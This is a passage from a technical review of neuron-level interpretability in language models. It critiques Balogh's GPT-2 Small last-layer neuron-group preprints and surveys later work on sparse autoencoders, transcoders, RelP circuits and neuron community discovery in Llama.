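The effect of removing all 20 neurons together is larger than the sum of the effects of removing each of the three groups alone, so the groups partly compensate for one another. It is also larger than expected from 20 average neurons. Removing the entire layer of 3,072 neurons raises perplexity by 16.9%, and an even share of that for 20 neurons would be about 0.1%.

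But these neurons have unusually long output vectors and many are nearly always active, so they should be compared with 20 other neurons like them in these respects. Balogh reports no random groups here. Setting the neurons to zero also removes the constant background they contribute. He measured only overall perplexity, which can't establish selectivity. That would require showing, for example, that removing the "paragraph boundary" neuron hurts predictions around paragraph breaks more than predictions elsewhere.

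It is doubtful that the Core belongs to an exception handler, because most of its neurons seem to fire on almost every token. They fire on 90 to 100% of exceptions, but another of Balogh's tables shows that nearly all the exception neurons fire about as often on exceptions as on other tokens, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.01. Only neuron 2123 and five others have higher ratios.

Balogh's main evidence that the Core acts as a unit is its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which two neurons both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The highest value is 0.998. He compares it with two independent neurons that each fire 95% of the time, which would score about 0.90. For independent neurons that fire on a share p of tokens, however, the score is

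`J = p / (2 − p)`

and at p = 0.999 this is 0.998. Two neurons that are always on will get a near-perfect score even if they have nothing to do with each other.

### Labels from top tokens

Balogh named the neurons by reading the tokens on which they fire and the tokens their output vectors promote. In the first preprint, he warns that nobody has validated the labels independently. The labels are especially unreliable for the consensus neurons. For example, he associates neuron 2928 with ordinals, lists and parallel structure, but it fires on 91% of tokens, and few of those can be ordinals or parts of lists. A label for a neuron like this should describe the tokens on which it doesn't fire.

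Balogh's earlier work gives another reason to think that a list of top tokens is a poor guide to when layer 11 matters. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), which covers six models, he tried to predict from the current token alone whether an MLP's nonlinearity was needed at that token. The correlation was below 0.05, and lists of tokens didn't carry over to new text, even from the same domain. Whether the nonlinearity was needed depended almost entirely on context.

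The output side has a bigger problem because four of the 27 neurons are entropy neurons, whose top tokens come from the small part of their output vectors that lies outside the unembedding's null space. These are neurons 2123 and 2910 from the Core, and 584 and 2378 from the Differentiators. All four are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues had already studied, though neither preprint cites that work.

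The problem probably extends to the consensus neurons. Balogh reports a cosine similarity of 0.838 between neuron 2123's output vector and the average output vector of the consensus neurons. If neuron 2123 writes almost entirely to the null space, about 70% of the squared length of that average (0.838²) must lie there too. Both sets of neurons may mostly be changing the scale of the final normalisation, whereas Balogh takes the similarity to mean that they push towards the same "safe vocabulary".

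This would also explain why the Core produces 54% of the output's length yet hardly affects perplexity. Balogh's explanation is that the Core adds a constant offset that the rest of the residual stream overrides. Ablating the Core with the normalisation scale frozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single neurons, could help decide between the two explanations.

Two of the labels fit their data particularly badly. Balogh calls neurons 584 and 2378 a "suppression pair" because they nearly always fire together. But on repeated text, capping neuron 2378 made the model much more confident, while capping neuron 584 made it slightly less confident. He also writes that neuron 2123 responds when the model "doesn't yet know what's happening". But when Stolfo and colleagues switched off the main induction head on repeated text, neuron 2123's activation fell substantially, so the head normally raises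 it in text where the next token is easy to predict. The first preprint's data agree with this, since neuron 2123 fires most where perplexity is only 5.4.

Balogh has shown that neuron 2123 has almost no net effect on perplexity, but the neuron may still be important, because this effect is an average in which gains and losses can cancel. If a neuron lowers the loss by 0.05 on half of all tokens and raises it by 0.05 on the other half, removing it leaves perplexity unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss, which would be 0.05 in this case.

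### A test of knowledge neurons

Balogh used the group to challenge the claim that some MLP neurons store facts. For each of 20 prompts about different facts, he used integrated gradients to estimate which 20 neurons in layer 11 most influenced the answer. This method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adds up its effect on the answer along the way.

On average, 7.3 of each prompt's 20 neurons were among Balogh's 27, whereas a random selection of 20 would include about 0.2. Eight of the 27 appeared in at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stores the capital of France shouldn't also be among the most influential for the chemical symbol of gold. When Balogh set each prompt's 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by eight percentage points on average. It rose in 17 prompts, barely changed in two and fell in one.

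This is good evidence that the method can pick out general-purpose neurons in GPT-2's last layer. Balogh's experiment can't support his further claim that editing a fact in the MLP weights changes "routing" rather than stored knowledge. He tested only the last layer, but the edits he has in mind target the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues found the most important activations for facts. The original work on knowledge neurons used BERT, and he leaves open whether his explanation applies there.

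The direction of the result is also odd. Integrated gradients give a neuron a positive score if it raises the answer's probability and a negative score if it lowers it, so removing the neurons with the highest scores should normally make the answer less likely. Perhaps Balogh ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their scores, in which case he removed many that lowered the answer's probability.

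He attributes the rise to the neurons pushing towards function words and drowning out the fact, which attention has already supplied. Another possible explanation is that neuron 2910, one of the eight that kept recurring, is an entropy neuron. Entropy neurons spread out the probabilities, so removing one raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely. Testing prompts on which GPT-2 is confidently wrong could distinguish the two explanations. If removing the neurons also makes the wrong answer more likely, they were regulating confidence.

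### What counts as firing

In the first preprint, neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens at a threshold of 0.1. In *Darkness Visible*, it fires on 70.9% at the same threshold, and Balogh has to raise the threshold to 1.0 to get back to 11.3%.

The likely reason is that the second preprint applies the threshold to the absolute value of the activation. GELU maps inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25 to outputs below −0.1. A neuron with an input of −0.5 has an activation of −0.15. Most people would call that neuron off, but it counts as firing under this definition. If the first preprint counted only positive activations, the extra 60% of tokens would be those where the activation is slightly negative.

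Balogh gives a different explanation, a large cluster of weak activations around 0.3. These must be positive, because a GELU never falls below −0.17. If they made up most of the 70.9%, neuron 2123 would also have fired far more than 11.3% of the time in the first preprint, which used a threshold of 0.1. At least one of the descriptions must be wrong, and a histogram of the activations would show which.

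The change also appears to affect the seven consensus neurons. They are on for an average of 74.5% of tokens in the first preprint and about 85% in the second. At the first preprint's rates, at least one of them would fail the second preprint's 75% criterion. All seven are off at once for 2.3% of tokens in the first preprint, but for only 0.1% (206 of 204,800) in the second.

These can't be the same kind of token. At zero consensus in the first preprint, perplexity is 7.7 without the MLP, so the correct token has an average probability of at least 1/7.7, or 0.13. In the second, the model's top candidate at zero consensus has an average probability of only 0.057 before the MLP. Balogh also describes the tokens differently, as function words in the first preprint and as paragraph breaks and rare word fragments in the second.

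The firing pattern seems to depend on how firing is defined. In the second preprint, five of the seven consensus neurons fire about as often when neuron 2123 is strongly active as they do in general, with ratios of 0.96 to 1.01. Under the first preprint's counts, the average ratio is about 0.4. The opposition between neuron 2123 and the seven is the best-supported result in this work, but it largely disappears when slightly negative activations count as firing. Results about "consensus" in one preprint therefore can't be combined with results in the other.

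### Does the layer hurt at full consensus?

In the first preprint, removing the MLP when all seven neurons are on raises perplexity by 10.1%, so the layer helps there. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh reports that at full consensus the MLP is harmful, because it lowers the average probability of the correct token by 0.020. The different token sets may contribute to this, but the two measures can disagree even on the same tokens. Here is an invented case with two tokens:

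| | Probability of correct token 1 | Probability of correct token 2 | Average probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the MLP | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 10.5 |
| With the MLP | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 5.0 |

The MLP lowers the average probability of the correct token but also halves the perplexity. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on one token outweighs a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 on another in the average probability, but the rise has a larger effect on perplexity, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Entropy neurons make the model less confident, so a layer that contains them would be expected to produce this pattern.

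Training minimised the loss, and therefore perplexity, so perplexity better measures whether the layer does what training rewarded. Even by Balogh's count of first-place predictions, the MLP helps at full consensus. It moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, a net gain in accuracy of about five percentage points.

Balogh suggests skipping the MLP on these tokens to save computation and improve predictions, and leaves the effect on overall perplexity to future work. The results in his first preprint are enough to estimate it, because a last-layer MLP affects only the prediction at its own position, so the effects of skipping it at different positions add up. Skipping it for the 25.9% of tokens at full consensus would raise overall perplexity by about 2.5%. The computation saved might justify this increase, but predictions would be worse overall.

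### Five layers or one

The preprints also differ on where the structure exists. In the first, Balogh finds it developing across layers 7 to 11, with one consensus neuron in layer 7, three each in layers 8 and 10, and seven in layer 11. Layer 9 has an exception neuron but no clear consensus group, and layer 0 has a pair of its own. In the second, he reports that only layer 11 has a readable program, and calls this "terminal crystallization".

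The later claim is based on an automatic search through all 12 layers for neurons that fire together. The highest Jaccard similarity outside layer 11 was 0.384, compared with 0.998 in the Core. But when Balogh ran the same search on layer 11, the highest value was 0.123. The search missed the structure he already knew was there, so its failure to find such a structure in the other layers is not evidence that they lack one.

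The survey seems to have gone wrong by comparing each layer's exception neuron with a neuron that is always on. That would explain why the highest similarity is always close to the exception neuron's firing rate (in layer 10, for example, the similarity is 0.384 and the firing rate is 38.5%). The 0.998, by contrast, seems to come from comparing neurons only on exceptions.

Balogh predicts that if the structure belongs to the last layer because that is the last chance to adjust the model's output, GPT-2 Medium should have it in layer 23 and GPT-2 Large in layer 35, rather than in layer 11. In the first preprint, he considers the opposite possibility, that clean on-off patterns appear only because GPT-2 Small has so few neurons per layer and would therefore fade in larger models.

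He hasn't tested either idea properly. For the first preprint he looked at layer 11 of Medium and layer 35 of Large, but used the same neuron numbers as in Small. As he acknowledges, these neurons are unrelated to those in Small, so the weak or absent patterns he found don't show whether the structure exists in the larger models. A proper test would search each model separately with the same fixed rules, using half of the text to choose the neurons and the other half to measure the gradient.

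Nobody appears to have replicated either preprint as of October 2026, although Balogh has published code and data. All the layer-11 results come from one author, one model and one corpus of encyclopaedia articles. An independent check would be useful because some of the published figures are inconsistent. In a side experiment, Balogh compared 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" instead of "struggled". He reports that the disambiguating word was harder to predict in the second sentence in 10 of the 15 pairs, by a median of 3.1 bits, but the values he lists for the pairs give 8 of 15 and a median of 0.3 bits.

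## Whether the findings carry over to larger models

Balogh left open whether the pattern in GPT-2 Small's last layer has a counterpart in larger models, and the same question is open for nearly all the clusters described so far. A finding about a cluster, such as one for years, can carry over in four ways. The method carries over if the same procedure finds groups in a larger model that pass the same tests. The type of cluster carries over if the larger model also has a group of neurons for years. Its function carries over if that group does the same job, such as predicting a year from the context rather than copying one from the previous sentence. The share carries over if such groups account for a similar proportion of the model.

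The types of neuron found in GPT-2 have carried over fairly well to larger models. LLaMA-2 7B has entropy neurons, and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters have suppression neurons near their final layers, as GPT-2 does. However, the share of neurons that are interpretable may be smaller in larger models. GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small, and GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored worse on larger models.

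### More than size changes

Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only one and a half times as many MLP neurons. The neurons themselves are a different kind of object. Llama, like most newer models, has gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

`a_i = SiLU(g_i) · u_i`  with  `g_i = w_gate,i · x`  and  `u_i = w_up,i · x`

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) has nearly the same shape as GELU, but a Llama neuron's activation is SiLU(g) multiplied by a second value, u. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. A Llama neuron can therefore add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, whereas a GPT-2 neuron can hardly subtract, because its activation never falls below about −0.17.

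Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, deal with this by counting each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so

`a ≈ g · u = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²] / 4`

Strongly positive activations come from inputs along the sum of the two weight vectors, and strongly negative ones from inputs along their difference. These directions are roughly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can come from unrelated inputs. Anyone who clusters Llama neurons by when they fire or what they promote should separate positive from negative activations first. Otherwise, a neuron that promotes years when its activation is positive and suppresses them when it is negative gets a single, misleading label.

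Llama also differs from GPT-2 in its normalisation, dividing the residual stream by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. A long vector added to the stream still shrinks everything else, so entropy neurons can work as before. However, a constant added to every coordinate has an effect in Llama, whereas GPT-2's normalisation removes it.

The training text also matters. Llama learned from many languages, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that fires positively on the English "it" and negatively on Russian nouns and pronouns. Llama 3 also splits numbers into pieces of at most three digits, so it has no single token for "1970" and can't have an exact counterpart to the GPT-2 neurons that raise the logits of whole years. If a GPT-2 cluster is missing from Llama, the cause may be something other than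 size. Comparing models within one family better isolates the effect of size.

### Why many researchers left neurons

Most recent work on larger models doesn't start from neurons at all, because so many of them are polysemantic. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the dominant remedy as interpreting a separately trained network instead, usually a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder turns a vector x from the model into a long list of features,

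`f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)`

and then rebuilds x by adding up one learned direction for each active feature. A transcoder has a similar form but learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never rebuilds a vector exactly, and the model may depend on what is missing. Researchers who trace a behaviour through SAE features are therefore left with an "error" term that has no interpretation. The features also depend on the size of the SAE. A larger one may split a feature for "north" into several, and some of these may fail to fire in cases the original covered, a problem called absorption.

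Clustering can partly undo the splitting. A forum post, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, grouped SAE features in GPT-2 Small by the cosine similarity of their directions, using an algorithm that leaves outliers unassigned. One cluster in layer 0 contains 17 features for compass directions, including four for "north". Another has the days of the week plus "yesterday". But the algorithm left at least 65% of the features unassigned in every GPT-2 layer, and over 90% in every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The team also didn't ablate any of the clusters, so the evidence for them has the same gap as the evidence for many neuron clusters.

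Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are really neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Across Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features rise from 57.9% to 82.8% of the features that fire in late layers. This doesn't mean that neurons become cleaner as models grow, because the transcoders all had the same width while the number of neurons increased. Shabalin and Piotrowski give this as the reason for the rising share of neuron features in the dictionary.

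They also argue that only neuron features reliably reappear in a transcoder retrained from a different seed. Their figures support a weaker claim. With 32,000 features, 78% of those that reappeared were neuron features, but with a million, only 48% were.

Neurons had clear weaknesses in the same comparison. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones were harder, a problem also seen in labelling GPT-2. In early layers, few transcoder features matched any neuron.

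A third option is to decompose the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

`W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ`

Each piece reads one direction v_c and writes one direction u_c, and Δ is a small remainder. Splitting W_out into the output vectors of its neurons is a special case, so this method can find neurons if they are the right units, or other directions if they aren't.

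The training is designed to find pieces of which only a few matter for any given token. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, should leave the prediction unchanged, even when an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination. This test is stricter than ablating one group. If two parts cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary ablation would wrongly class both as idle. Ablating a neuron cluster could mislead in the same way if the cluster contains an entropy neuron and another neuron with nearly the opposite output vector.

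Braun and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, and they used the pieces their method finds to edit how the model predicts emoticons. But their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 Small, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a large model.

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues questioned whether researchers needed to abandon neurons as the unit of analysis. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of neurons that could make a verb agree with its subject. Finlayson and colleagues had studied the same task in GPT-2 by patching one coordinate at a time. The sentences have four structures, ranging from "The parents" (followed by "are" or "is") to "The athlete that the managers like" (followed by "does" or "do"). For each structure, the team used 300 pairs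 of singular and plural sentences to choose neurons and another 40 pairs to test them.

The score m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. To evaluate a circuit (here, a set of chosen neurons), the team used mean ablation and two measures:

`faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)`

`completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)`

Here m_full is the intact model's score, m_none is the score with all the candidate neurons ablated, m_circuit is the score with all but the chosen neurons ablated, and m_rest is the score with only the chosen neurons ablated. If these are 4.0, 0.5, 3.65 and 0.85, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

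Measuring both faithfulness and completeness helps detect redundant neurons. If the model has a spare set of neurons for agreement, a circuit that leaves them out can still be faithful. But ablating that circuit will do little harm, and the resulting high completeness score will show that the circuit left out neurons that can do the same job.

When Arora and colleagues first ranked candidates by integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP outputs, at similar scores. They think this is because the neurons are a privileged basis and the output coordinates aren't. Helm-Burger's description suggests that he damaged output coordinates in GPT-2 XL, and the 100-fold difference suggests that this choice could matter a lot.

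SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but a better way of ranking neurons closed most of the gap. This method, RelP, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence as usual.
2. For the gradient calculation only, treat the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the sigmoid inside each SiLU as constants.
3. Halve the gradient wherever an MLP layer multiplies its two inputs.
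4. Work backwards from m to get the gradient for every neuron, and multiply it by the difference between the neuron's activations in the singular and plural sentences.

The halving prevents double counting. If g is 3, u is 2 and the sigmoid is about 1, the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 × 2 for g and 2 × 3 for u, a total of 12, which halving reduces to 6. RelP needs one backward pass, while the team used ten for integrated gradients. The team used the simplified model only to rank the neurons and ran all the ablations on the real one.

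With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits also stayed small when the team ranked neurons without the matching singular or plural sentence. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and close in size to circuits of SAE features. The method therefore works in at least two model families.

Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position, so a neuron that works at three positions counts three times, as neuron 12056 in layer 19 does in one of their lists. The 200 may therefore include fewer than 200 different neurons, but ablating a neuron only at certain positions is also more precise than removing it everywhere. The attention heads seem to have kept running in these tests, in which case the neurons didn't handle agreement alone. The averages used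 for ablation may also have helped. If they come from the same kind of sentence, they already contain the information that a verb is due, and the circuit only has to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

The task is also narrow, since the 40 test pairs for each structure follow the same template as the training pairs. The team didn't measure what else the model loses without these neurons. Low completeness shows that the neurons matter for agreement in such sentences, but it would be equally low if ablating them also ruined tense, pronouns and punctuation.

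### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced a question that takes two steps, asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question, after the researchers had removed 12 by hand. From these they chose 23 whose automatic descriptions, from Choi and colleagues' project, seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

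| Group | Neurons | Example of what a member responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | (No description given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Is" in sentences about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looking at the model's answer. Every group except "State" changed the model's first choice in ways that fitted its label, making five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

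They also tested one "Say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 such questions. In most of them, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, so the neuron's role isn't limited to Texas.

These interventions target small, labelled groups in a modern model, but the groups aren't clusters in the sense used for GPT-2. The researchers formed them by reading descriptions, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the members naturally belong together. They chose a different multiplier for each group and report no random groups for comparison. The other 234 neurons also had high scores but remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits of this size are still too large to interpret easily and call for principled ways to cluster their neurons.

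### Neurons for arithmetic and short phrases

Arithmetic is a convenient test because the right answer is known and the prompts are easy to vary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and found sparse sets of neurons that implement rules of thumb, such as detecting whether a number in the sum lies within a certain range. In an invented example, one neuron might favour answers between 60 and 80 when the first number is about 40, and another might favour answers ending in 3. Neither neuron computes the sum, but together they narrow the answer to 63 or 73. The ten "greater than" neurons in GPT-2 Small work in a similar way.

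Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that do base-10 addition, and the model reuses many of them for questions about months, weekdays and hours. A label such as "months" would fit these neurons on some prompts but wouldn't describe the computation they perform. The label "greater than" had the same problem in GPT-2.

Simpler types of neuron also appear outside GPT-2. Elena Voita and colleagues had earlier found neurons in OPT, Meta's family of models, that detect single tokens and short token sequences, much like GPT-2's unigram neurons.

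### A search across ten million prompts

All of these studies in larger models began with a chosen behaviour. Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire instead looked for groups in Llama 3.1 8B first, then asked what the groups did. Their plan is close to Helm-Burger's from 2022 but avoids several of its problems.

For each of ten million prompts, taken from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, they scored every neuron at the last token by

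`score = | a · ∂ log p / ∂a |`

where a is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. As a check, the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest average scores on ordinary sums included 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had found.

They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared on the same prompts. Some neurons matter for so many prompts that they often appear with all the others, so the team measured the strength of a link as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. If one neuron appears in 1% of the ten million prompts and another in 0.1%, they would appear together on about 100 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. The team required a z-score of at least 8, which here means at least 180 shared prompts.

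The Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, divided the graph into communities. One setting controls how strong the links inside a community must be. No single value suited every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues used six and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared in more than a fifth of all prompts.

A community had to pass three tests within a chosen set of its layers, on a further ten million prompts. The tests use KL divergence, which measures how far a changed prediction is from the original.

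| Test | What the team set to zero | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | Divergence of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons in those layers, except those always on | Divergence of at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in those layers, except those always on | Divergence of at least 0.7 |

The third test is there because keeping a community is no achievement in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

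### Six neurons after "an"

The best-studied community has six neurons spread over six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons changed the prediction greatly, with a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. Removing the other neurons in those layers, about 86,000 of them, except for four that are always on, gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

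GPT-2 Large has an "an" neuron that raises the probability of "an" itself. The "an" neurons in Llama act one token later, fitting the next word to an article already in the text. Someone comparing only the labels would conclude that the cluster had carried over from GPT-2 to Llama, even though the neurons have different functions.

The six neurons can largely stand in for one another. On 100 prompts, with all other MLP neurons in those layers removed, the average divergence was 0.06 with all six and 4.56 with none. The strongest neuron alone brought it down to 0.68. Yet removing any one of the six from the full group made almost no difference, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time would have dismissed them all. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". Gurnee and colleagues suspected something similar of GPT-2's year neurons, but Shilov and colleagues tested every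 combination.

However, in one community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### The missing test for selectivity

None of the three tests measures how much removing a community harms unrelated predictions. The closest evidence is that, of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" community passed, 99.7% ended in "an". This doesn't establish that the community is selective, because a prompt counts only if the community is sufficient as well as necessary. If removing the six neurons also spoiled predictions in legal text, where hundreds of other neurons contribute, the community would fail the sufficiency test there and those prompts would not be counted.

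Shilov and colleagues measured two of the quantities in the selectivity formula used for GPT-2: the harm to the target behaviour from ablating the community and from ablating random neurons. They didn't measure the harm to other behaviours from either ablation. Ablating the six neurons on random prompts that don't end in "an", and repeating this with six comparable neurons from the same layers, would supply the missing measurements. For the other communities, it would be most useful to compare each with communities that share its layers but have a different label.

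The existing results rule out the worry that, across the search as a whole, any collection of influential neurons would pass. As a control, the team shuffled the neurons among communities within each layer, preserving each community's size and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. In a smaller experiment on a million prompts, the real communities passed on 9.94% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones on 2.91%. The real communities clearly do better, but the pass rate for the shuffled ones isn't negligible. Perhaps some single neurons are strong enough to make any community that includes them pass.

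### How much of the model such groups explain

In the full experiment, at least one community passed on 10.3% of prompts. A community passed if it accounted for what the MLP neurons in one or more layers contributed at the last token, though not necessarily for the whole prediction. The figure falls to 8.7% if a community has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve layers. Communities of no more than 16 neurons were enough on 6.7% of prompts.

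A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. These are some of its categories:

| Function | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases ("each other") | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding back a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

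Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, so small differences mean little. Even so, the figure for topics, which Helm-Burger set out to find, is strikingly low. Llama has topic communities, such as those for football and abstract algebra, but they explain only 3% of the covered prompts. The table uses a single setting of the algorithm, which covered 5.7% of all prompts, so topic communities explain fewer than one prompt in 500. A topic group may well influence many more predictions too weakly to pass the tests. Still, small groups of neurons seem better suited to fixed phrases, formats and grammar than to subject matter.

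A negative result on broader abilities supports the same conclusion. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) linked skills to whole architectural modules in Llama and Vicuna, a model derived from it, and used the Louvain algorithm to find communities in the resulting network. The communities of skills didn't match categories of cognitive function, although each community of modules had its own combination of skills. The study leaves open whether a search at a finer scale than modules would have found specialised neurons.

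The search by Shilov and colleagues could also have missed a lot. Like Louvain, Leiden puts each neuron in only one community at each setting. Looking only at the last token misses neurons that act earlier in the prompt. The team also left out the last two layers because even single prompts depended on too many neurons there, so the search couldn't have found a counterpart to Balogh's group or to last-layer entropy neurons. The 10.3% is therefore specific to this procedure and this mix of text, and the true share of predictions that depend on small groups could be much higher.

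It is unknown whether that share grows or shrinks with model size. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a model hold more features without making its neurons less sparse. If they are right, Llama's neurons could be easier to group than GPT-2's even though Llama is larger. Running Shilov and colleagues' published code on all four sizes of GPT-2 would show how the share changes with size when the architecture and training data stay the same.
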